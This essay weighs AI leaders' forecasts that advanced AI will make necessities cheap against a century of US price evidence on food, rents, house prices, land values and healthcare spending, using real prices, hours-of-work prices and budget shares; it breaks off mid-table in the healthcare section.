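# Would advanced AI make food, housing and healthcare cheap? Evidence from a century of prices

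## What the claim says and how falling prices are measured

Food, housing and healthcare take more than half of what an average American household spends. Several people who build AI systems or invest in AI companies expect advanced AI to make most of these necessities cheap. Advanced AI means AI that, together with robots for physical work, can do most of the tasks people now do for pay. No economy has yet run on such systems, so the evidence on this forecast comes mainly from how prices changed over about a century as machines took over the work in some industries and not in others. "Cheap" has several meanings, though, and a good can get cheaper in one sense but not in another.

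### The claim in its proponents' words

The fullest early statement of the claim is *Moore's Law for Everything*, an essay by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Moore's law is the observation that for decades computer chips became about twice as powerful, for the same price, every two years. Altman (2021) asks readers to imagine housing, education, food and clothing becoming "half as expensive every two years" for decades. At that rate, a $400,000 house would cost $12,500 after ten years and about $390 after twenty. Altman presents this as a rallying cry and gives no date, but he concludes flatly that "Everything necessary will be cheap" and that everyone will have the money to buy it.

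Altman writes that AI will lower the cost of goods and services because "labor is the driving ...". His example is a house that robots build on land the owner already has, using solar power and materials that the robots mine and refine on site. The house would cost little more than renting the robots, and the rent would also be low if other robots built them.

Altman grants that televisions, computers and entertainment got cheaper in the United States over the previous couple of decades, while housing, healthcare and higher education got much more expensive. So his claim is that AI will break this pattern by making housing and healthcare cheaper, as earlier technology did with televisions.

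More recent statements are at least as bold. At a company town hall in January 2026, Altman called AI "massively deflationary" and said things would get "radically cheaper" as long as nobody gets the policy around it wrong (Tangermann, *Sam Altman Says AI Will Cause Massive Deflation*). Elon Musk, whose companies develop both AI and robots, went further in July 2026. He predicted that by 2036 machines will produce more than people can consume, money will stop mattering, and falling prices will be the main economic problem (Lichtenberg 2026, *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*). The investor Vinod Khosla agreed, but "only if the politics permits this great abundance." OpenAI's policy paper of April 2026 is more guarded. In the passages quoted in Gardels's *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*, the company writes that people *should* see lower costs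 and that it will have failed if only a few benefit.

The most useful version for anyone who wants to test the claim is also the least sweeping. In October 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen took Altman through the household budget item by item, in *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), an episode of Conversations with Tyler. On food prices Altman said "I would bet down", and that he would be very disappointed if they had not fallen within a decade. He also bet on cheaper healthcare, since cures and cheap treatments could replace expensive care for chronic illness that works poorly. Housing "just looks super hard", and he saw no direct way for AI to fix it soon. That is a long way from halving the price of everything every two years. (Cowen himself, though an optimist about the technology, expects it to lower the cost of living only slowly, as he wrote in Marginal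 Revolution's *A household expenditure approach to measuring AI progress* (2025).)

### What has to happen for prices to fall

For AI to make a necessity cheap, AI has to do the work, production costs have to fall as a result, sellers have to pass the saving on, and higher prices for scarce inputs must not cancel it. Proponents tend to argue that production costs will fall and assume the other conditions, which are where food, housing and healthcare differ most from televisions.

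Whether AI does the work depends on more than its ability. Altman told Cowen that people trust other people much more than AI, even when the AI doctor is better, and that society may take much longer to get comfortable with the change than to build the systems. Laws can also keep AI from doing some work. In *Why AC is cheap, but AC repair is a luxury*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Danco (2025) expects governments to protect jobs by requiring a human to perform or sign off on certain tasks. Danco therefore forecasts that some things will become "orders of magnitude cheaper" and others more expensive. The increases would come from what economists call the Baumol effect, in which wages that rise with productivity elsewhere push up the price of services whose own productivity grows slowly.

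How far costs fall depends on how much of the cost is labour. Suppose wages make up half the cost of a product and AI removes nine tenths of the wage bill. The total falls by 45 percent, less whatever the AI and the robots cost. The non-wage half limits how far the price can fall. Altman replies that this half is labour too, because the timber and cement a builder buys include the wages of loggers, quarry workers and drivers in their price. This is a fair point, and a builder's own payroll therefore understates what automating the whole supply chain could save. But some costs are not wages at any stage of the chain, such as land rents, payments for mineral rights and the profits of a firm with no close competitor.

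Competition normally makes sellers pass savings on to buyers. Altman expects profit margins to go "dramatically down on most goods and services". He was discussing hotel booking, where a customer's AI agent could find a room through one service and book it through whichever charges least. His prediction seems plausible for hotel rooms, but it applies less easily to a patient whose insurer pays the bill or a tenant in a city with hardly any vacant flats, since neither can do much to punish a seller who keeps the savings.

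Scarcity could keep some prices high. Altman's robot-built house stands on land "you already own", so his example leaves out the price of land, which robots cannot make. Elsewhere in the 2021 essay, though, he calls land one of the few truly finite assets and assumes that American land will roughly double in value over ten years, somewhat faster than in the past, as people come to understand what AI will do. In a February 2025 blog post, *Three Observations*, he again expects many prices to fall dramatically, while the prices of land and luxury goods may rise even more. Homebuyers who save on construction, or who have grown richer, could bid against each other for the same plots, so that the savings on construction go to landowners. Scarce energy could also keep prices up for a while. Altman answered "Electrons" when Cowen asked what one thing would let the industry have more computing power.

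### What households spend now

A fall in any of these prices would matter more if people spend more on that item. US households spent an average of $81,905 in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Expenditures* (2026), which draws on the government's Consumer Expenditure Survey of what households buy.

| Category | Average spending in 2025 | Share of all spending | Largest parts |
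|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | $27,790 | 33.9% | Shelter $17,626; utilities and fuels $4,931 |
| Food | $10,633 | 13.0% | At home $6,491; restaurants and other food away from home $4,142 |
| Healthcare | $6,470 | 7.9% | Health insurance $4,310; medical services $1,260 |

Shelter, meaning rent and the costs of owning a home, takes up more than a fifth of the average household's budget. Halving its price would save that household about $8,800 a year, while halving the price of all food, including restaurant meals, would save about $5,300. Help from AI would therefore be worth most in shelter, the category where Altman sees the least prospect of it.

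Poor households are harder to describe with one number because their shares of income and shares of spending differ widely. Any budget share quoted for them therefore needs to specify which it is. The fifth of households with the lowest incomes had an average income before tax of $18,125 in 2025 but spent $37,935, more than twice as much. This group includes retired people who live on savings and others whose income is low only for a year or two. The US Department of Agriculture Economic Research Service's *Food spending as a share of income declines as income rises* reports that the lowest fifth spent $5,498 on food in 2024, or 33.0 percent of income before tax, compared with 12.2 percent for the middle fifth. That $5,498 is roughly 15 percent of the lowest fifth's total spending in 2025. The figure is approximate because the years differ, but it is not far above the 13 percent for households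 in general.

The healthcare figure has a different problem, because the survey covers only what households pay themselves, such as their share of insurance premiums and the fees and prescriptions that insurance does not cover. It leaves out the employer's share of the premium, which is the larger share for most Americans with insurance through work. It also leaves out government spending on Medicare, the public insurance for people over 65, and Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes. Households bear much of this cost anyway, through taxes and through wages that would be higher if employers spent less on insurance. The 7.9 percent figure therefore captures the spending families notice but understates what healthcare costs them. If AI made treatment cheaper, much of the benefit might reach them as higher pay or lower taxes rather than through the prices they see.

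### Real prices and hours of work

Label prices are almost useless for judging whether something became cheaper over a century, because nearly all prices and wages rose many times over. Economists correct for this in two main ways.

The real price is the price adjusted for general inflation, usually by dividing it by a consumer price index, which tracks the cost of a broad basket of goods and services. It shows whether something became more expensive or cheaper relative to other things. The hours-of-work price is the price divided by an hourly wage, which gives the hours someone on that wage must work to buy the thing. It shows whether the thing became easier for that worker to afford. The result can depend on the wage chosen, because a factory worker's pay and the average wage may change at different rates.

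An invented example shows how much the two can differ. The price of a good rises from $1 to $20 over a period in which prices in general also rise 20-fold and wages rise 60-fold, from 50 cents an hour to $30. Every year, a worker works 2,000 hours and buys 100 units of the good.

| Measure | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price on the label | $1 | $20 | 20 times higher |
| Real price, in dollars of the starting year | $1 | $1 | None |
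| Hours-of-work price | 2 hours | 40 minutes | Down by two thirds |
| Share of the worker's income | 10% | 3.3% | Down by two thirds |

The real price of this good never fell, but real wages tripled, so buying it now takes a third as many hours of work. Both measures are correct, but the second doesn't show that people got better at making this good relative to others, because higher wages made everything with a steady real price easier to afford.

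The last row of the table assumes that the worker still buys 100 units, but people often buy more of a thing, or a better version of it, as they get richer. If the worker now buys 300 units, yearly spending on the good rises from $100 to $6,000 and its share of income returns to 10 percent, although each unit still takes only 40 minutes to earn. A budget share, the part of income or spending that goes to one category, therefore does not measure price. It can also fall when the price has not changed. The middle fifth of American households spend far more on food than the lowest fifth, but a much smaller share of their income, although both groups shop in the same country in the same year.

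Price is easy to confuse with spending, which also depends on how much people buy. Cowen suggested to Altman that people would *spend* more on healthcare because there would be more treatments to buy and more years of life in which to buy them. Altman replied that he would bet on people spending less, and then that he would bet on healthcare getting cheaper. If each treatment gets cheaper but people buy many more of them, Cowen could be right about spending and Altman about price. In recent data, average household spending rose 4.3 percent between 2024 and 2025 while consumer prices rose 2.6 percent, so households bought somewhat more or somewhat better goods and services. Spending on rented homes rose 10.8 percent, but we can't tell from that figure alone how much of the rise came from higher rents.

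Real prices are also a limited test of a claim about *everything*, because they are relative and cannot all fall together. If every price in the economy halved overnight, the price index would halve too, and every real price would be unchanged. Only a comparison with wages or incomes would show the gain. The gain also need not come as deflation, a fall in the general level of money prices, as Musk and Altman suggest it would. Central banks try to keep inflation low and positive. If they succeed in a boom, money incomes rise faster than prices, and people end up as well off as they would have been with deflation.

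Measuring prices in hours of work makes sense for the past century, when wages mostly rose, but it would work badly in an economy where few people sell their labour. Altman expects the price of many kinds of labour to "fall toward zero". For someone who lives on wages, a loaf at half the price is no easier to buy if the hourly wage has halved too. The 2021 essay therefore pairs cheap goods with a plan to give people money, funded by a yearly tax of 2.5 percent on the value of large companies and private land. Altman estimates that this could pay each American adult about $13,500 a year within a decade.

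### Quality, productivity and automation

A price comparison also has to hold the product constant, but products change over decades. Quality adjustment is the attempt to separate a change in price from a change in what the buyer gets. In healthcare, the preferred measure is the price of a fixed result, such as a treated heart attack, instead of a fixed service, such as a day in hospital. The two prices can move in opposite directions. If a day in hospital doubles in price but patients recover in a quarter of the time, the hospital part of the treatment costs half as much. Altman's hope that cures will replace chronic care is a forecast about the price of results, and it could come true even if no doctor charges less per visit.

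Moore's law describes a fall in quality-adjusted prices, since the chip costs the same and does twice as much. For computing, that is nearly as good as halving the price, because two weak chips can often do the job of one strong one. A similar improvement in housing helps much less. A family that cannot afford the rent on a small flat gains nothing when the same rent would get them a flat twice as comfortable, unless someone also offers a plainer flat for less.

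Behind prices stand the costs of production, and economists track those with two measures of productivity. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity is output per unit of all measured inputs combined, with machines and buildings counted as well as hours. In terms of growth rates:

total factor productivity growth = output growth − (labour's share of costs × growth in hours) − (capital's share of costs × growth in capital)

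The difference matters because labour productivity can rise without any saving. If a bakery replaces half its bakers with ovens that cost as much as the wages they save, output per hour of labour doubles but a loaf costs the same as before. Total factor productivity doesn't rise in this case, because it counts the ovens as an input too. It is also more closely tied to prices. As long as profit margins hold steady, the price of a product grows about as fast as the average price of its inputs, minus the growth in total factor productivity. An AI system that costs nearly as much to run as the worker it replaces would therefore lower prices very little, even if it greatly raised output per hour.

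Automation is a narrower idea than either measure, since it means only moving a task from people to machines or software. Productivity can grow without it, as when a farmer sows a better variety of wheat and harvests more grain from the same hours of work. Similarly, when a shop has customers scan their own groceries, its measured output per hour rises because unpaid customers now do much of the cashier's work.

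## A century of food and housing prices

Food, which looks like the best precedent for the claim that machines can make a necessity cheap, became more affordable for American households mostly because wages rose. They spent more than two fifths of their budgets on food in 1901 and spend about an eighth now. But relative to other consumer prices, food costs about as much as it did in 1913, when official price data begin. Housing shows no comparable gain in affordability, and the evidence conflicts on whether American rents rose or fell in real terms over the twentieth century.

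### Food against other prices

US food prices rose about 35-fold between 1913 and October 2026, while consumer prices overall rose about 34-fold. On government indexes that set the 1982 to 1984 average at 100, food rose from 10.0 to 352.4 and all consumer prices from 9.9 to 337.5. The 1913 figures come from the US Census Bureau's *Consumer and Gross Domestic Price Indexes* (2003), and the 2026 figures come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2026). The real price of food was therefore about 3 percent higher than in 1913, though rounding in the 1913 figures could account for part of that increase.

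The ratio moved a good deal in between. In 1932, during the Great Depression, food was 23 percent cheaper relative to consumer prices than in 1913. In 1974, after two years of steep increases, it was 11 percent more expensive than in 1913, but neither change lasted.

The general index includes food. *One hundred years of price change* (Reed 2014) puts food at about a third of the index in the late 1930s, and its weight is now 13 percent. If food makes up a third of the basket and halves in price while nothing else changes, the whole index falls by a sixth, so the real price of food falls by 40 percent instead of 50. The ratio therefore understates swings like the one in 1932, but it would still show a large change over the whole period. If food and the total both rose about 34-fold, everything else must have risen by roughly as much.

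A more serious complication is that the food index now covers different foods than it did in 1913. *Average Food Prices* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2013) lists the dollar prices of 16 plain foods in January 1913 and a century later. Consumer prices in general rose about 23.5-fold over that century, and ten of the 16 foods rose by less. Eggs rose only five-fold, so their real price fell by more than three quarters. The real price of milk fell by more than half. Bread and cheese rose slightly faster than prices in general, and potatoes rose 39-fold. The typical food on the list rose about 18-fold, so someone who still bought the groceries of 1913 would have done better than the food index suggests.

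Restaurants explain part of the difference. Since 1982–84, the real price of groceries has fallen by 4 percent, while the real price of restaurant meals and other food away from home has risen by 19 percent. Restaurant prices include the labor of cooking and serving, which the index counts as food.

### Prices at the farm gate

The prices farmers receive fell far more than retail prices. In *The Post 1990 New Normal*, Zulauf, Paulson and colleagues (2023) divided the Department of Agriculture's price index for all US crops by the consumer price index for each year from 1912 to 2022. Real crop prices peaked in 1920 at 409 percent of their 2018–2022 average. They fell sharply until 1932, recovered to 345 percent in 1944, and then fell until about 1991. The 2018–2022 average was about three quarters below the 1920 peak and about 70 percent below the 1944 level. World wars had raised prices in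 both starting years, so these percentages exaggerate the underlying trend.

A series that starts in the quieter year of 1913 still shows a large fall. Gardner, in *Indexes of the retail cost of food and the farm-value component*, divides the retail cost of food into the farmer's part and everything added later, such as processing, transport and retailing. Farmers received 46 percent of the retail price in 1913 and 21 percent in 1999. Combined with general inflation, Gardner's indexes imply the following for a basket of food that cost $100 in 1913, in constant dollars:

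| Part of the retail price | 1913 | 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Farm value | $46 | about $17 |
| Everything after the farm | $54 | about $65 |
| Total | $100 | about $83 |

The farm part fell by almost two thirds, which on its own would have taken $29 off the basket. The later stages then added back about $11. (The sums are approximate because Gardner's early index numbers are small and rounded. The official food index also rose somewhat more than Gardner's retail series over these years, so the saving to shoppers may have been smaller.)

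The farmer's share was still 47 percent in 1950, and all of its fall came after that. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Food Cost Review, 1950-97* notes that groceries now include more packaging and preparation, such as in frozen dinners. Some of the added cost after the farm therefore pays for work that households used to do at home, rather than for inefficiency in shops and factories. A price index only partly separates that extra service from a higher price for the same food.

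After 1980, farm prices continued to fall much more than grocery prices. Beckman, McLaughlin and colleagues (2020) found in *Agricultural Productivity, Food Prices, and Consumer Food Expenditures* that real farm prices fell by about half for soybeans, 60 percent for corn and more than half for beef, pork and chicken between 1980 and 2018. Real grocery prices were only 2 percent lower in 2019 than in 1980. Eggs fell 27 percent and ground beef 18 percent, but white bread fell just 1 percent, and fresh fruit and vegetables became more expensive, partly because shops now sell them out of season. Wheat got much cheaper, but it accounts for little of the price of a loaf, and cheaper wheat doesn't lower the cost of baking, delivering and selling bread.

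### Food in hours of work

An American worker needed 39 minutes to earn the price of a half-gallon of milk in 1919 and seven minutes in 1997. Reason's *Buying Time* (1998) also reports that a dozen staples, enough for three meals a day, took 9.5 hours of work to buy in 1919, 3.5 in 1950 and 1.6 in 1997. According to the newspaper column *No Rain On This Parade*, the work needed to buy a three-pound chicken fell from 2 hours and 37 minutes to 14 minutes, and for a pound of ground beef it fell from 30 minutes to six.

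These falls are much larger than any in the real prices, because an hours-of-work price also falls when real wages rise. Between 1919 and 1997, the staples' hours-of-work price fell by 83 percent, while the official food index fell only 9 percent relative to other prices. The relative price of plain staples probably fell by more than 9 percent, as the 1913–2013 list suggests, but higher real wages must account for much of the remaining fall in their hours-of-work price. Real wages rose because productivity rose across the whole economy, including in factories and offices unrelated to food. The same rise in wages made haircuts easier to afford, even though barbers' work was hardly automated.

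The measured fall in food prices also depends on whose wage is used. In *Falling Food Prices for Blue-Collar Workers in the United States*, Pooley and Tupy priced 42 foods and found that a blue-collar worker had to work 27.3 hours to buy them all in 1919 and 3.9 hours in 2019, a fall of 86 percent. For an unskilled worker, the time fell from 47 hours to 10, or 79 percent. The unskilled worker therefore had to work 1.7 times as long as the blue-collar worker in 1919 and 2.6 times as long in 2019.

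Most of these calculations come from people with a case to make. The milk, chicken and beef figures trace back to an essay from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas. In the Dallas Fed's *1997 Annual Report*, the bank's president introduced it as part of a series of "optimistic looks" at free enterprise. Pooley and Tupy write for Human Progress, a project devoted to showing that life has improved. This doesn't cast doubt on the direction of the trend, since anyone can divide a price by a wage, but the choice of items and dates needs scrutiny. Starting in 1919 distorts the comparison little, because food was only about 6 percent more expensive relative to other prices that year than in 1913.

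A more recent example is less convincing. Human Progress' *It's Time to Shelf the Myths About Food Prices* reports that the work needed to buy a holiday dinner for ten fell from 3.22 hours in 1986 to 1.76 in 2025. Food prices overall rose slightly faster than other prices in that period, so blue-collar pay would have had to almost double in real terms for all food to become that much more affordable. It grew far less than that. The dinner probably doesn't represent ordinary groceries well, because supermarkets often discount holiday food to attract customers.

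### Food's share of the budget

In the longest record of food budgets, food fell from 42.5 percent of household spending in 1901 to 13.1 percent in 2002–03, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Spending on food* (2006). The fall was almost the same in New York and Boston. In 2025 the overall share was 13.0 percent.

The Department of Agriculture instead divides food spending by disposable income, which is income after tax. People save some of that income, so the same groceries make up a smaller share of it than of total spending, and the two records do not form one series. Maday (2011) reports the department's figure for 1929 as 23.4 percent. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Average share of income spent on total food in the United States* gives 16.8 percent for 1960 and 9.9 percent for 2000. The whole decline between 1960 and 2000 came from food eaten at home, which fell from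 13.3 percent of income to 5.7 percent. The share spent on restaurants and other food away from home rose from 3.6 to 4.2 percent.

Even within this series, figures from different editions don't always match. The department estimated the 1929 share at 23.9 percent in an earlier edition. The USDA Economic Research Service's *U.S. consumers spent 11.2 percent of disposable personal income on food* put the 2023 share at 11.2 percent, which the department later cut to 10.6 percent. Comparing an early year from one edition with a late year from another can show a rise or fall of a percentage point that never happened.

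During the Depression, between 1929 and 1933, the food price index fell by 37 percent, but food's share of disposable income rose from 23.4 to 25.2 percent because incomes fell even faster. Income also explains much of the difference between countries. Beckman and colleagues report that food at home took about 6 percent of household spending in the United States, 13 percent in France, 22 percent in China and 33 percent in Egypt, where households have less money and food is among the last things they can cut.

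Likewise, most of the decline in food's share of American household budgets since 1901 comes from higher incomes. As people became several times richer, they bought more and better food, but not several times more of it. The retail index shows no fall in the real price of food over the century as a whole. Such a fall would have lowered the share further.

### Food since 2000

| Measure | Earliest | Mid-century | Around 2000 | Latest | Source |
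|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real farm-gate crop prices (2018–22 = 100) | 409 (1920) | 345 (1944) | about 124 (1991) | 100 (2018–22) | Zulauf and colleagues |
| Retail food relative to all consumer prices (1913 = 100) | 100 (1913) | 104 (1950) | 96 (2000) | 103 (October 2026) | *Consumer and Gross Domestic Price Indexes*; Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Hours of work for 12 staples | 9.5 (1919) | 3.5 (1950) | 1.6 (1997) | – | Reason |
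| Blue-collar hours of work for 42 foods | 27.3 (1919) | – | – | 3.9 (2019) | Pooley and Tupy |
| Share of household spending | 42.5% (1901) | – | 13.1% (2002–03) | 13.0% (2025) | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Share of disposable income, older edition | 23.4% (1929) | 16.8% (1960) | 9.9% (2000) | 9.7% (2018) | Maday; USDA Economic Research Service |
| Share of disposable income, current edition | – | – | 10.4% (1997) | 9.7% (2025) | Zeballos and Sinclair |

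The long declines in farm prices and in food's share of household budgets had mostly ended by about 2000. Real crop prices have shown no trend since 1991, which Zulauf and colleagues call unprecedented in their 110 years of data. Food's share of disposable income stayed between 9.6 and 9.9 percent from 2000 to 2018. In the current edition of that series, the share spent on food at home fell from 6.1 percent in 1997 to 4.8 percent in 2025, but a rise in the share spent on food away from home offset almost half of that fall (Zeballos and Sinclair 2026, *Food Prices and Spending*).

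Retail food has become slightly more expensive in real terms this century. From 2002 to October 2026, food prices doubled, while consumer prices in general rose 88 percent. Much of the increase in food prices came from 2021 to 2023. Food prices rose 3.9 percent in 2021 and 9.9 percent in 2022, the fastest since 1979 according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Food Price Outlook* (2026), which cites bird flu, the war in Ukraine and high energy costs. In 2023, groceries rose another 5.0 percent and restaurant meals 7.1 percent. Food inflation then slowed to 2.3 percent in 2024 and 2.9 percent in 2025, with a forecast of 2.9 percent for 2026, but prices did not fall back to their earlier level. In August 2026, food cost 2.7 percent more than a year earlier, while prices in general were up 3.4 percent.

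Poor households notice such increases most. In 2024 the lowest-income fifth spent 33.0 percent of before-tax income on food, five times the share of the highest-income fifth. Beckman and colleagues give a little over 35 percent for 2014, so the before-tax share has fallen only slightly since then. Reason's *Thankfully, We Don't Have To Spend As Much of Our Incomes* describes a much larger fall, from around 58 percent in the early 1980s to just under 33 percent. But the first figure is a share of after-tax income and the second a share of before-tax income, so the comparison is a weak guide to the size of the fall. Both figures also overstate food's share of what these households actually spend.

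### Rents

For housing, the longest official US series covers rents. Reed gives yearly growth rates for successive periods, from which one can work out how real rents changed:

| Period | Rent, growth per year | All consumer prices, growth per year | Change in real rent over the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1913–1929 | 2.7% | 3.5% | −11% |
| 1929–1941 | −2.3% | −1.3% | −12% |
| 1941–1951 | 2.5% | 5.8% | −27% |
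| 1951–1968 | 2.0% | 1.7% | +5% |
| 1968–1983 | 5.7% | 7.3% | −20% |
| 1983–2013 | 3.3% | 2.9% | +13% |

Over the century to 2013, rents rose roughly 13-fold and consumer prices overall more than 23-fold, so real rents fell by almost half. Real rents have risen since, and in October 2026 they were 34 percent above their 1982–84 level but still more than a third below their 1913 level. Taken at face value, these figures show more progress in rented housing than in food, whose real price did not fall.

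These figures are hard to take at face value because the largest drop came between 1941 and 1951, when the government controlled prices for part of the time and kept controlling many rents after it had freed most other prices. From February 1946 to August 1948, food prices rose 55 percent and rents less than 9 percent. A controlled rent saves money for the tenant who has the flat, but it is not the price at which a newcomer can find one. Reed makes a similar point about wartime goods in general, that shortages and rationing kept many people from buying at the official low prices.

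The official index can also miss rent increases outside wartime. Landlords often raise the rent between tenants, and a survey of sitting tenants may not pick this up. *The Price of Housing in the United States, 1890–2006* (2024), by Lyons, Shertzer, Gray and Agorastos, avoids the problem by using rents advertised in newspapers. By this measure, real rents in American cities rose by about 20 percent between 1890 and 2006.

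Advertised rents are also imperfect, because advertisements contain little information about the quality of flats, which improved over time. Some of that 20 percent may reflect improvements such as better plumbing. Even so, advertised rents seem closer to what someone looking for a home had to pay, and the official decline is probably too large. Neither series shows a fall close to that in crop prices. But as wages grew, a worker paying a steady real rent needed fewer hours of work to cover the same flat, so renting became more affordable for the same reason that food did.

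### Why buying can get dearer when renting does not

A rent pays for a month or a year of housing. The purchase price of a house pays for all the years to come, so it also depends on interest rates and on what buyers expect to happen. A simple version of the relationship is:

house price = yearly rent after running costs ÷ (return that buyers require − expected yearly growth in rent)

Suppose a house would earn $12,000 a year in rent after costs, buyers want a return of 6 percent, and they expect rents to grow by 2 percent a year. The house is worth $12,000 ÷ (0.06 − 0.02), or $300,000. If interest rates fall and buyers now accept 5 percent, it is worth $12,000 ÷ (0.05 − 0.02), or $400,000. Its price has risen by a third with no change in the rent, the building or the cost of construction.

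High interest rates raised the monthly cost of owning a home in the late 1970s. From 1975 to 1981, Reed reports, the rent index rose 7.1 percent a year, while the official index for all shelter, which then included mortgage interest, rose 10.5 percent a year. The shelter index has risen 56 percent in real terms since it began in 1953, but it is awkward to use over long periods because in 1983 the Bureau of Labor Statistics stopped counting house prices and mortgage interest and began estimating what owners would pay to rent their own homes.

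The measure that matters depends on the household. Tenants care about rent, and first-time buyers care about the price and the interest rate together. An owner who has paid off the mortgage loses little when prices rise, and gains if they sell and move somewhere cheaper.

### House prices, land and buildings

*No Price Like Home* (Knoll, Schularick and Steger, 2017) provides the broadest long-run evidence on purchase prices, with yearly house prices for 14 advanced economies from 1870 to 2012. Real house prices stayed roughly flat until the middle of the twentieth century and then rose strongly, though the size of the rise varied widely between countries. The paper attributes about 80 percent of the rise since the Second World War to higher land prices.

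The value of the land under a house is the price of the house minus the cost of replacing the building, which is estimated from builders' costs. For example, a hypothetical house sells for $200,000, with the building and the land each worth $100,000. Decades later, it sells for $500,000 in constant dollars, and replacing the building would cost $160,000. The land is now worth $340,000, so it accounts for $240,000 of the $300,000 increase, or 80 percent.

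Because the value of land is calculated by subtracting building costs from the house price, any error in estimating those costs carries over to it. It also includes the value of permission to build. A plot where the law allows a block of flats can be worth many times as much as the field next to it, and the subtraction can't separate the value of scarce land from that of scarce permits. Still, the error would have to be very large for building costs, rather than land, to explain most of the rise in house prices. This makes it less likely that cheap construction will make housing cheap. In the invented example, if robots put up the building for nothing, the price would fall from $500,000 to $340,000, still far above the original $200,000.

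In the United States, a new home cost about 7.8 hours of work per square foot in 1920, according to Inman's *Real cost real estate shrinking* (2004). The Spokesman-Review reports 6.5 hours for the 1950s and 5.6 for 1997, from the same Dallas research as the food figures. The price in hours of work fell by 28 percent in those 77 years, compared with 83 percent for the dozen staples over almost the same period. Real wages grew by much more than was needed to produce a 28 percent fall, so a square foot of new house must have become more expensive relative to other goods.

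The price of a whole house rose much more. *Buying Time* reports that the median new house sold for $4,700 in 1920 and $140,000 in 1997. After inflation, the 1997 price was about 3.7 times the 1920 price. Much of the difference from the figures per square foot is because new houses got larger. At the 1997 wage of $13.18 an hour, a $140,000 house took about 10,600 hours of work to buy, which at 5.6 hours per square foot implies a size of about 1,900 square feet.

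Dividing by floor area is the usual correction for size, but it ignores quality. Many American homes in 1920 had no electricity or indoor toilet, so buyers got more with each square foot in 1997, and adjusting for quality as well would show a larger fall in hours of work. Dividing by floor area can also overstate the fall, because a bigger house spreads the cost of the plot, the kitchen and the boiler over more floor. The price per square foot can therefore fall simply because houses grew. None of these series tracks the price of the cheapest decent home, which is what matters to a family on a tight budget. The hours-of-work figures also stop in 1997, so they leave out almost three decades in which real rents rose.

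### Causes that a price series leaves open

Crop prices are the clearest case of a necessity getting cheaper as machines took over the work, but the timing alone doesn't prove that machines caused the fall. Ates (2024), in *Inflation-adjusted price indices for corn, wheat, and soybeans show long-term declines*, attributes the decline to higher productivity in growing crops, which is very likely right for the trend as a whole. But higher productivity does not explain the price collapse of the early 1930s, when people had lost their incomes and farmers could not find buyers, or the recovery that followed. Zulauf and colleagues trace that recovery partly to government programmes that cut production.

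Economists looking at much the same prices also disagree about whether the decline will resume. Ates attributes the more recent rise to growing populations and incomes, biofuels and a weaker dollar, and expects prices to fall again as those pressures ease. Zulauf and colleagues note that since about 1991 yields per acre have grown too slowly to meet the growth in world consumption without more land, and think prices could stay level. The price history is consistent with both views, so choosing between them requires evidence on yields, land and demand.

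Food prices can also rise or fall sharply with no change in technology. Bird flu killed hens, and eggs cost 21.9 percent more in 2025 than in 2024. Farmers then rebuilt their flocks, and by August 2026 eggs cost 23.0 percent less than a year before.

House prices can rise even when builders become more efficient, because savings on construction can end up in the price of land. Rent controls in the 1940s also kept rents low without making housing cheaper to provide.

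## A century of healthcare spending and prices

Over the past century, food's share of American household budgets shrank, while healthcare's share of national income more than quadrupled. Medical services also became much more expensive relative to other things during the second half of the twentieth century, according to official indexes. But economists who measured the price of results, such as surviving a heart attack, found that medical care became cheaper in some of the same years. Their findings differ from the indexes mostly because they defined the product differently.

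### Spending since 1929

The Committee on the Costs of Medical Care, a privately funded group that included doctors and economists, made the first thorough survey of what Americans spent on health. In its final report, in 1932, the committee estimated that they spent about $3.7 billion in 1929. That was about 4 percent of national income and $30 a person, or about $550 in 2024 prices. In 2024 the country spent $5.3 trillion, or $15,474 a person (California Health Care Foundation, 2026). Real spending per person therefore rose about 28-fold, while real income per person rose roughly sixfold.

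Most of the increase in healthcare's share came after 1960, when it was still only about 5 percent of GDP. It reached 13 percent in 1998 and nearly 18 percent in 2017, as Dauda, Dunn and Hall (2020), in *Are Medical Care Prices Still Declining?*, report. Since then it has barely changed, apart from a temporary jump during the pandemic. It was 18.0 percent in 2024, up from 17.7 percent a year earlier, according to CMS's *National Health Expenditures 2024 Highlights*. (CMS, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, is the federal agency that keeps the national health accounts. It revises them every five years, most recently in January 2026, so older publications give slightly different shares.)

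CMS expects the share to rise again. Using 2023 data, it projects that health spending will be 20.3 percent of GDP in 2033, or $24,200 a person before adjusting for inflation. From 2028 to 2033, CMS expects health spending to grow 5.3 percent a year and GDP 4.1 percent.

Other rich countries spend a smaller share of their income on healthcare than the United States does, but their shares have risen too. Germany, France, Japan, Canada and Britain each spent between about 4 and 7 percent of GDP on health in 1970, and each now spends roughly 11 or 12 percent. In a comment printed with *Pricing Heart Attack Treatments* (Cutler, McClellan and colleagues, 2001), the economist Frank Wykoff warned that medical spending in Japan, Canada and Germany was also threatening to outgrow the money available for it. The unusual features of American health insurance may help explain why the United States spends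 so much more than the others, but they can't be the whole reason spending rose, because it also rose in countries with very different systems.

### The official price of medical care

The real price of healthcare in the United States more than tripled between 1950 and 2016, according to *Why Are the Prices So Damn High?* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2019), which uses the government's price indexes for consumer spending. Healthcare prices therefore rose an average of at least 1.7 percent a year above general inflation. Real hourly pay probably did not triple over those years, so a given medical service, unlike food and rented homes, did not become easier to afford as wages rose.

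The increase was fastest in the 1980s, when the medical part of the consumer price index rose 3.6 percentage points a year faster than prices across the economy (Cutler, McClellan and colleagues, 1996, *Are Medical Prices Declining?*). Between 2000 and 2017, the gap was only about half a percentage point a year (Dunn, Hall and Dauda, 2022, *Are Medical Care Prices Still Declining?*). CMS figures reproduced in Awesome Capital (2026) imply that health prices then rose more slowly than prices across the economy, by 15 percent compared with 23 percent between 2018 and 2024.

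| Period | Health prices relative to prices across the economy, per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1960s and 1970s | +1.2 and +1.5 points | Cutler and colleagues |
| 1980s | +3.6 points | Cutler and colleagues |
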